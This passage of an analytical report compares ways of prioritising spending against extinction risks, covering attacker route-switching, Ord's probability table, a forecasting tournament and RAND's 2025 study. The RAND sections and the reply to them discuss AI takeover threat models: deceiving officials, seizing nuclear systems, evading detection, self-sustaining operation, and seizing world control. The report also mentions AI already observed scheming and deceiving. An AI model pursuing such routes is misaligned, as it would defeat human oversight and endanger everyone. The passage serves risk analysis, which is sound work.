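Attackers may give up rather than switch routes. In Bier's model, an attacker goes ahead only if the attack's expected value exceeds its opportunity cost, which covers the resources it would use up, the expected retaliation and whatever else the attacker could have done instead. Suppose attackers give up when their chance of success is below 5 per cent. Closing the 8 per cent route then stops them altogether, which lowers the chance of a successful attack by eight percentage points instead of six. Hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba are a real example, since switching to another kind of attack, such as kidnapping an ambassador,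 would do little to get them there. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the rate of attempts to divert aircraft to Cuba fell by about a third after the country made hijacking a crime in 1970.

Skill also limits attackers. The three chances in the example assume an attacker who can use every route, but most people who could manage one route would have almost no chance with another. If half of all attackers can use only the 8 per cent route, closing it cuts the average chance from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, because half now have no chance and the others have 2 per cent.

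An attacker may also not know that another route exists, but publishing a list of routes would remove that protection. This information hazard makes secrecy more valuable than it is in the main model, where Bier and colleagues find that the defender does better to show her defences. Showing them steers the attacker towards less damaging targets and may deter an attack altogether. When every route ends in extinction, no target is less damaging, so deterrence is the only benefit left. Bier adds that secrecy and deception may help when attackers are unsure what a target is worth, as with decoy computers that security staff set up for hackers to find.

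Changing route also takes time. If moving to the 2 per cent route takes three more years of preparation, and the police have a 20 per cent chance each year of uncovering the plot, only about half of such plots will be attempted, which lowers the chance of success to about 1 per cent. A block that only delays an attacker can therefore be worth having, provided someone is looking for him.

All four obstacles would hinder a lone amateur most, a well-funded state much less, and a superintelligent AI perhaps hardly at all.

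Blocking a route can also reduce the risk by less than the gap between that route's chance of success and the next one's. The most serious reason is that the defender may be wrong about the next route. If she has missed one with a 5 per cent chance of success, closing the 8 per cent route gains three percentage points, though she will believe it gained six. The second route may also get easier once attackers concentrate on it and learn from one another's failures. Hausken, in *Choosing what to protect*, observes that Bier and her colleagues leave out how much effort the attacker puts in. Attackers with one route left can put all their effort into it, which may raise its chance of success above what it was when they had several to prepare for.

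### What hijackings cannot tell us about extinction

The evidence on terrorism supports the idea that attackers switch routes. It doesn't show how many would switch between routes to extinction, because none of the attacks studied came close to causing it. Enders and Sandler could estimate substitution only because there were enough attacks of each kind to count each quarter for 21 years.

Hijackers also had different aims from someone trying to cause extinction. Most wanted money, transport, attention or political concessions, all of which require other people to be alive afterwards. Several kinds of attack could serve such an aim about equally well, which makes switching easy. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have far fewer methods to choose from, if any, and would find it harder to switch between them. A group that can hijack an aircraft already has most of what it needs for a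 kidnapping, whereas moving from one extinction route to another, or even between biological methods, might take years of new training. This suggests that attackers would switch more slowly than hijackers did. But anyone that determined would also be less likely to give up, and nobody has data to show whether this matters more than the slower switching.

Frequent, smaller attacks can also be a poor guide to the worst one. Dugan and colleagues found no recorded hijacking attempts on flights from US airports for eight years from 1992, then one failed attempt in 2000. The next hijackings in their data are those of 11 September 2001, so the worst attack came when the low number of hijackings made the defences look better than ever.

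## The Precipice: dividing effort by estimated probability

Economists could measure how hijackers responded to metal detectors because they had data on hundreds of hijackings. Human extinction has no such record, so a funder who wants to match spending to risk has to rely on estimates. The best-known are in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord assigns a probability to every major risk and proposes a rule for using those probabilities to set a budget.

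Each number is Ord's best guess at the chance that a risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, so it covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction. The right-hand column below, added for this report, divides each of his estimates by their sum.

| Risk | Ord's estimate | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
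| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | under 0.001% |

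Unaligned AI roughly means AI whose aims conflict with human values, and anthropogenic risks are risks people create. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, the "other" row includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord estimated the total risk at about 1 in 6.

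Under his principle of proportionality, the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk when the risks are equally tractable or when nobody knows which are more tractable. If the foundation with ten research teams were the only funder in the world, it would put about five teams on AI, two on engineered pandemics, two on unforeseen risks and one on the "other" row. Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage would get about a sixth of a team between them.

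A real foundation is one funder among many, so Ord advises it to move the world's spending towards the right proportions. It might therefore give nothing to climate change, because governments and companies already spend so much on it.

The rule sends nearly a fifth of the money to unlisted routes, so it is far from pure selective blocking. It is less clear what two teams would do about dangers that nobody has foreseen. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests research on how to set priorities and work to improve decision-making in institutions, and Ord's own recommendations include scanning the horizon for new risks. These are all forms of broad coverage. But the 1 in 30 estimate behind that share is probably the least certain in the table, since there is no mechanism to examine and no past record to consult.

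Ord's figures also allow for the work he expects people to do. He wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay the same. This makes the figures awkward to use as a guide to spending. A risk may look small partly because Ord expects others to deal with it, and if funders ignore it for that reason, the estimate will be too low.

### How far the figures can move

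Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the top two risks, putting engineered pandemics at 1 in 10 and AI at 1 in 30. But even if nuclear war were three times as likely as Ord estimated and AI a third as likely, nuclear war would carry only about a tenth of the risk from AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a subject, and suggests that even the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after years of research. If the AI estimate were ten times too high and the nuclear war estimate ten times too low, the two risks would be equal.

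Four years later, in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the four best-known risks. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For both pandemics and AI, he thought some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

The estimated climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for somewhere between the lower two of four standard scenarios, partly because people had acted. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of warming they thought likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. Like the asteroid surveys, the narrower range showed that the world was already safer than people had feared.

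On nuclear war, Ord pointed to the invasion of Ukraine and the coming expiry of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. He also noted that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after supplying about 45 per cent of the money for it. Its withdrawal strengthens the case for funding the work even if the probability of war stays the same.

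He gave no new numbers, because the originals were rounded and none had changed much. This shows how little events change the table. If the risk from nuclear war had doubled, its share of a proportional budget would have risen from half a per cent to about one per cent, enough to add a twentieth of a team.

### How risks combine

The estimates in the table add up to 19 per cent, which is more than Ord's rounded figure of 1 in 6. Adding them double-counts futures in which more than one of the catastrophes would have happened. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each one, and the total risk comes to just under 18 per cent, close to Ord's figure.

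Ord shows why this matters with a more extreme example, in which two independent risks are 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 10 per cent of 90 per cent, or 9 per cent, so the total risk is 91 per cent. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90 per cent, while removing the larger lowers it by 81 points, to 10 per cent. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller one but 81 times as valuable to remove, because most of the worlds saved from the smaller risk would be lost to the larger one anyway.

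With Ord's estimates, the effect is slight. The risk from AI in his table is 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and removing it would be worth about 111 times as much as removing the risk from nuclear war. For most purposes, a funder can simply add the risks.

Correlation changes the result. Two catastrophes are positively correlated if they tend to happen in the same circumstances, such as when governments have stopped cooperating. In the extreme case, the 10 per cent catastrophe would happen only in worlds that the 90 per cent one would also destroy, so the total risk is 90 per cent and removing the smaller risk does not reduce it. At the other extreme, the two never coincide, so the total risk is 100 per cent and removing either one reduces it by the full 10 or 90 percentage points.

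So if the individual risks are held fixed, positive correlation between them makes the total risk smaller and strengthens the case for starting with the largest. It also suggests the alternative of working on shared risk factors, because if two risks rise together due to a common factor, work on that factor reduces both.

### Where the proportional rule comes from

Ord credits the principle to Owen Cotton-Barratt and doesn't derive it in the book. It follows from an assumption about what money buys.

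Suppose returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of the spending on a risk removes the same fraction of that risk. Going from £10 million to £20 million then achieves as much as going from £1 million to £2 million, so a pound does a tenth as much good at the higher level. If *p* is the size of the risk, *x* the amount spent on it and *k* its tractability, the spending removes

*k* × *p* × ln(*x*)

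and the next pound removes *k* × *p* ÷ *x*. A budget is as good as it can be when the next pound would do equal good on every risk, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a pound from one to another. If *k* is the same for all the risks, that means *p* ÷ *x* must be the same too, so spending has to be proportional to probability. With risks of 8, 2 and 1 per cent and £11 million to spend, the best division is £8 million, £2 million and £1 million.

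If a funder has no reason to expect one risk to be more tractable than another, the expected value of *k* is the same for all of them, so the calculation gives the same division of effort.

Logarithmic returns can at best describe the middle range of spending. They imply that the very first pound is infinitely valuable and that enough doublings of spending would remove more than the whole risk.

One advantage of the proportional rule is that dividing a risk into smaller items doesn't change its total share of effort. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers, and sets out five things he could have meant, from systems that try to seize power to systems that faithfully obey a malicious owner. If the 10 per cent covers all five, at 2 per cent each, they get the same combined share as a single risk of 10 per cent.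 But a funder who starts with the largest item on the list would switch from AI to engineered pandemics if AI were split this way.

### If each unit of spending halves a risk

The best budget changes if each unit of spending halves the risk it goes to. If the risks are again 8, 2 and 1 per cent, small enough to add together, a funder with two units should spend both on the largest. The first unit cuts that risk from 8 per cent to 4 and the second cuts it from 4 to 2, so the total falls from 11 per cent to 5. Splitting the two units equally among the three risks would leave a total of about 6.9 per cent.

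| Division of the budget | Risk left after 2 units | Risk left after 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5.0% | 0.75% |
| In proportion to probability | 5.4% | 1.15% |
| Even | 6.9% | 1.09% |

With ten units, the best plan is to spend five on the first risk, three on the second and two on the third, which reduces each to 0.25 per cent. Proportional spending now does worse than an even split, because it puts more than seven units into the first risk, cutting it to 0.05 per cent, and leaves the other two above 0.5 per cent each.

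In general, when each unit of funding halves a risk, the funder should reduce the largest risk until it equals the next largest, then reduce both together. Defenders facing an attacker who switches routes should do much the same, but the funder's only reason is diminishing returns. A small budget should therefore go to the largest risk, and spending should spread to more risks as the budget grows.

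The asteroid surveys offer a rough check on which assumption is closer to the truth. The share of large asteroids still undiscovered fell from about 80 per cent in 1998 to 10 per cent in 2011, which is three halvings in 13 years. The next halving took about 14 years, even with better telescopes. The later halvings therefore took more effort than the early ones, as one would expect if the truth lies somewhere between the two assumptions. There is no similar record for pandemics or AI.

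### Asking 169 forecasters

Under either assumption the budget depends on the probabilities, and Ord's estimates are one person's judgement. The most ambitious attempt to improve on them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant subjects. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two.

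Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes the design. Participants went through four stages in which they made forecasts, explained their reasons, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Correct forecasts of extinction can't be rewarded after the event, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Because their funders were worried about information hazards, they left questions about engineered diseases out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey afterwards.

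The table compares the groups' median answers with Ord's figures, which cover a slightly longer period and a wider range of outcomes.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts on each subject: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered diseases | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

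A proportional budget depends only on each risk's share of the total, so if the superforecasters had divided all of Ord's numbers by 20, their priorities would have matched his. But they disagreed about the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, which is 100 to 1 in Ord's figures and about 5 to 1 in theirs. Hadshar, whose post gives these figures, says the superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and nuclear war about ten times as likely as natural causes. The figures don't support the first of these claims.

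The effect on a budget is large. Of £100 divided among these three causes, Ord's estimates would give £74 to AI, £25 to engineered diseases and £1 to nuclear war. The superforecasters' would give £82, £2 and £16, and the experts' £66, £22 and £12. AI comes first every time, but second place goes to engineered diseases on Ord's and the experts' figures and to nuclear war on the superforecasters'. (Ord's figure for engineered diseases has had other critics. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* describes estimates of 1 to 3.3 per cent by 2100, which it finds common among leading effective altruists, as "a bit too high".)

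There is also a gap in the superforecasters' own column between the named causes, which sum to less than half a per cent, and their median for extinction from all causes, which is 1 per cent. Some of the difference may be their allowance for unlisted routes, but a gap can appear without one, because the medians for separate risks need not sum to the median for the total. If three forecasters each put 1 per cent on a different risk and nothing on the other two, the median for every risk is zero, yet the median total is 1 per cent.

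### Why nobody changed their mind

The organisers hoped that four months of argument would bring the two groups together, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others.

One explanation is that participants were defending positions they already held. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the result is less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation rather than weighing the evidence impartially, and had little fear of being proved wrong about such distant events. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

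Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI. He thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Fatigue can't have helped either, since 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out.

The disagreement was only partly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent, so the groups still differed by a factor of six.

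Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median probability of 0.088 per cent for extinction from AI. The five best-scoring AI experts gave a median of 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small social circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years. Five experts are also too small a sample to support a strong conclusion.

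The wording of the question may affect estimates as much as the choice of respondents. When the same institute surveyed the public, asking for odds, such as "1 in a million", produced estimates of extinction about a million times lower than asking for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament was probably smaller, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as strong would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

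The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

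The follow-up gives good reason to distrust the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but not to believe the experts about extinction. On all 38 questions together, the groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. A funder therefore cannot tell from the follow-up whether 0.38 or 3 per cent is nearer the truth.

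### When the calculation may be wrong

For some risks people can calculate a probability instead of guessing it, and the results are often reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a funder shouldn't take such results at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

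P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term is the calculated risk, slightly reduced. The second comes from the possibility of error and can be far larger when the calculated risk is tiny. For example, a one in a thousand chance of a mistake could turn a calculated risk of one in a billion into a real risk of about one in a million.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Hospital staff, with patients' lives at stake, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. A calculation can also fail because its theory or model is wrong, even if all the arithmetic is right. In 1954 an American nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because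 the designers' model left out a reaction.

The paper's main examples come from particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 per cent, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

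There was an error. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. When they corrected for this, their bound on the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and how much the flaw matters depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate.

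One objection is that if nothing can be proved perfectly safe, the argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also show that finding independent arguments for the same conclusion can shrink the second term. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, that if they didn't, they could not lose their electric charge, and that if they could, the survival of certain dense stars shows they would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger.

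Allowing for the chance that an estimate is flawed can make little difference to a budget divided by probability. Suppose Ord's estimate for stellar explosions has a one in a thousand chance of being badly flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The estimate then rises from one in a billion to about one in a million, but stellar explosions still receive less than a thousandth of one per cent of the budget.

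For the largest risks in the table, allowing for possible errors lowers the estimate instead of raising it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the case for a 10 per cent risk from AI is badly flawed, and that the risk would then be only 1 per cent. The overall figure falls to 7.3 per cent, unless Ord's 10 per cent already includes such doubts, as he presumably intended. Argument error is a good reason to distrust an analyst who dismisses a risk because of one tiny number, but it gives little reason to reorder Ord's list.

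### The missing half of the formula

Ord estimated the probability of every risk on his list but did not estimate how tractable any of them is. Under logarithmic returns, the best spending on a risk is proportional to *k* × *p*, its tractability times its probability, so his estimates alone do not determine how to divide spending. Ord thinks AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. If a doubling of spending removes three times as large a fraction of the risk from engineered pandemics as of the risk from AI, the two should still get the same amount. If it removes ten times as large a fraction, engineered pandemics should get more than three times as much as AI.

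Differences of that size are quite possible. Scientists know a good deal about how diseases spread, and much of the remaining work on pandemics is engineering and regulation. Researchers still disagree about how a catastrophe from AI would unfold, which makes it hard to say what would prevent one. In the extreme case, as Hadshar observes, if nothing could be done about the risk from AI, the size of the risk wouldn't matter.

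In Ord's defence, he limited the principle to cases where tractabilities are equal or unknown, and guesses about tractability can be badly wrong. Ord recalls the expert consensus in 2020 that a Covid vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. An analyst who had given pandemics lower priority because vaccines take so long would have been proved wrong within months.

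But most people who work on these problems have some idea which are more tractable, and even a weak opinion should shift a funder's budget a little. A funder who ignores that opinion is using a rough guess about probability while discarding an equally rough one about tractability.

The tournament's participants seem to have considered more than probability when the organisers asked them to divide up money. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but both they and the experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and the most time from 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when imagining how to spend $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to existing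 spending.

### Whose ranking is it?

Existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a more basic criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", ties the study of extinction to a particular moral outlook that gives great weight to the very long run and hopes for a vast, technologically advanced future. Few people hold that outlook, and they are not typical of humanity, but everyone would have to live with the priorities they set. Cremer and Kemp also objected to vague definitions and arbitrary ways of dividing up the risks. They wanted a wider range of approaches and more democratic decisions about how much risk to accept.

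The tournament's results support part of this. Its superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13 per cent, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The same forecasts would therefore lead someone to rank nuclear war first if they wanted to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, and AI first if they cared most about the survival of the species. Forecasting can't show which aim should come first. Ord's endpoint, the loss of humanity's long-term potential, changes the ranking again because it includes futures in which everyone survives but, in his view, something of great value is lost.

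Expert forecasts can also be criticised as narrow. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so when they agree with Ord, the agreement is partly among people who know each other.

But the superforecasters also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and only 9 per cent of them had been to such a meetup. This suggests that AI's top ranking doesn't depend entirely on membership of the movement, though in their estimates the risk from AI is about five times that from nuclear war, rather than 100 times. People also don't need to share Ord's hopes for the distant future to want to prevent everyone's death this century.

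A more democratic process could settle what people want to protect and how much they would give up for it, but it would be less useful for estimating probabilities. Members of the public did far worse than the tournament's participants on the questions that have since been resolved, and their answers about extinction changed a millionfold depending on the wording. A funder could reasonably take its aim from a citizens' assembly and its estimates from forecasters, but forecasters can only estimate the risks they are asked about, and choosing those risks is partly a question of values too.

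## RAND's 2025 study: testing three routes from AI to extinction

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined whether and how an AI could kill everyone but, unlike Ord and the tournament's forecasters, gave no probability. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but Michael Vermeer, the lead author, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team doubted such figures were much use for policy.

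The RAND researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They set out to refute the hypothesis, which would take only one convincing scenario.

The team counted only complete extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, because they wanted to take the claim about extinction literally. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, so the study covers how easy extinction would be to cause but not how likely it is.

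The RAND researchers examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For climate change, the scenario that turned out to matter was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet.

### The survivor test

Assuming a world population of 8.2 billion, as the table does, a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population, so even a disaster on that scale would fall well short of extinction.

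| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

A disaster that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills 99.99 per cent sound almost equally final, but the first leaves a hundred times as many survivors, and both leave far more than Vermeer's minimum. (The forecasting tournament used a similar threshold.)

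The table's figures also depend on the disaster reaching everyone. If it misses one person in a hundred, 82 million people survive even if it kills everyone else. Isolated communities are therefore a large part of why RAND's researchers found extinction so hard to bring about.

Humanity's chances can depend on how survivors are distributed as well as how many there are. If 820,000 survivors are scattered at random, a town that had 10,000 people would have one survivor on average, who would struggle to find food, let alone start a family. Whole communities that the disaster never reached would still have families, skills and stores, so a much smaller number of survivors might be enough.

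RAND recognised some of these limits. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's warning that even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". RAND also wrote that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case none would have to pass the survivor test alone.

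If each of two disasters left one person in 1,000 alive, either one alone would leave 8.2 million survivors. The two together would leave 8,200 if surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other. The combined effect would probably be smaller, because people remote enough to escape the first would be more likely than others to escape the second. Even so, three routes can occur in seven combinations (three alone, three pairs and all three at once), and assessing each route separately covers only three of the seven.

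### Three different verdicts

The RAND researchers considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the officials who make those decisions, or it might gain control of nuclear systems without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. This agrees with ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, though the climate models behind such conclusions still differ.

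RAND's researchers could not determine whether a pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. To cause extinction this way, an AI would need people or very capable robots to act for it in the physical world. It would also have to reach communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, even after the pandemic had killed the people who kept its power and computers running.

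Malicious geoengineering gave the most surprising result. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer thinks that a large enough release could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable, the study called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute. The release would require an industrial-scale effort hidden from international monitoring.

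Vermeer summed up these results by saying that it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, for an AI to kill everyone. That is a fair summary of the three verdicts together, but individually they are less reassuring. The researchers dismissed one route, could not settle the second, and judged the third physically possible but were not sure that AI had much to do with it.

The wording of the hypothesis also made it hard to refute. Only a scenario that is "conclusively" a threat counts against it, so a scenario that the authors merely cannot rule out does not refute it. The same evidence would also not have refuted the opposite hypothesis, that AI could cause extinction by at least one of the three routes.

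### Four capabilities

From the three scenarios, the authors drew a list of four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four capabilities would fail to cause human extinction. Vermeer also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen it scheme and deceive.

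This list may be more useful to a funder than the three verdicts. All three routes require all four capabilities, so keeping an AI from acquiring any one would block all three routes. If only the geoengineering route were closed, an attacker who could switch routes would still have the next easiest route's chance of success.

The four requirements are not independent, so needing all four makes extinction less unlikely than it may seem. An AI that is good at persuading people could persuade them to give it control of physical systems, or to build the machines that would let it manage without them. If an AI had a 50 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all four about 6 per cent of the time if the chances were independent, but 50 per cent of the time if the same advance brought all four at once.

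It is also uncertain whether routes outside the study need the same four capabilities. The study's claim about intention is similarly limited to the three scenarios it examined, in which it says extinction would not be plausible unless someone was deliberately seeking it.

Other scenarios involve no such intention. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any simple goal could be dangerous in a sufficiently powerful AI. An AI built to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better, and people would die as a side effect. Whether this could happen is disputed, but a safeguard designed to detect only an AI that aims to cause extinction would miss it.

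The fourth capability has stronger support. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records one speaker's argument that powerful AI is likely to arrive before AI that can sustain itself. If civilisation collapsed, an AI that could not sustain itself would stop working while some humans were still alive. The RAND study makes a similar point about current systems, whose infrastructure would almost certainly shut down during a deadly enough pandemic.

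The argument works well for an AI that causes a sudden collapse, but less well for a patient one, which could keep its human maintainers alive and working until it had machines to replace them.

### What RAND recommended

Vermeer recommends blocking some routes to extinction alongside broader work. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the chemicals that heat the planet most, and better surveillance for pandemics. He points out that people could destroy themselves without AI's help. Each of these measures addresses one route and would help whether the danger came from an AI or from people.

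He also recommends AI safety research, even to readers who do not believe that AI could cause extinction, because the same work would reduce smaller, more certain harms. He rejects halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

Vermeer lists having fewer nuclear warheads among the ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but this recommendation doesn't fit the study's own test. If nuclear war cannot cause extinction, having fewer warheads does not directly reduce that risk. The recommendation makes sense if nuclear war is a risk factor that would leave survivors less able to withstand the next disaster, or if an attacker might combine it with something else. The study allows for both possibilities, but a conclusion about nuclear weapons alone does not account for either.

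The case for restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases is simpler. RAND found this route to extinction physically possible, and a government can see and regulate large chemical plants much more easily than it can inspect an AI's objectives. Studying specific routes is a good way to find measures like this. Restricting these gases also helps against human attackers, which work on an AI's goals would not do.

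### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The month after the RAND study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about extinction, published a critical reply. The Observatory argued that the researchers had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three routes they examined, and that they were in effect trying to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves.

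The Observatory's other main objection was that those who take power seldom do so by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or hire them to do what it wanted. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

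This is a serious challenge to the survivor test. Isolated communities survive a pandemic because it ends before it reaches them or because they can keep it out. Neither would protect them from an AI ruler that knows where they are and can keep trying to kill them for centuries. The RAND study asked whether one disaster could kill everyone before the survivors recovered, but an AI that already controlled the world could prevent the recovery.

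The objection, however, first requires showing that an AI could seize and keep control of the whole world, which is most of the difficulty. The Rotterdam figure offers little support for this. The bombing led to surrender because a large army had already invaded and the Dutch had no realistic hope of stopping it. German control then lasted only five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI would be free of such outside opposition only after defeating every country.

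An AI that took control would also need a reason to kill the people it ruled. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledge this is contestable. Under Ord's definition it could well be one, even if everyone survived. So RAND and the Observatory partly disagree about which outcome to study. Even if RAND is right about extinction, its conclusion may not reassure someone who worries about permanent rule by machines.

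In the discussion that followed, one reader defended the study's scope as deliberately narrow and said that bringing in loss of control changed the question. RAND had asked how hard it was to kill everyone, and losing control of AI does not make nuclear weapons any better at doing that. This is a reasonable defence of the study but a weaker one of the article, because its title asked whether AI could really kill off humans, and most readers would expect an answer to cover a takeover followed by extinction.

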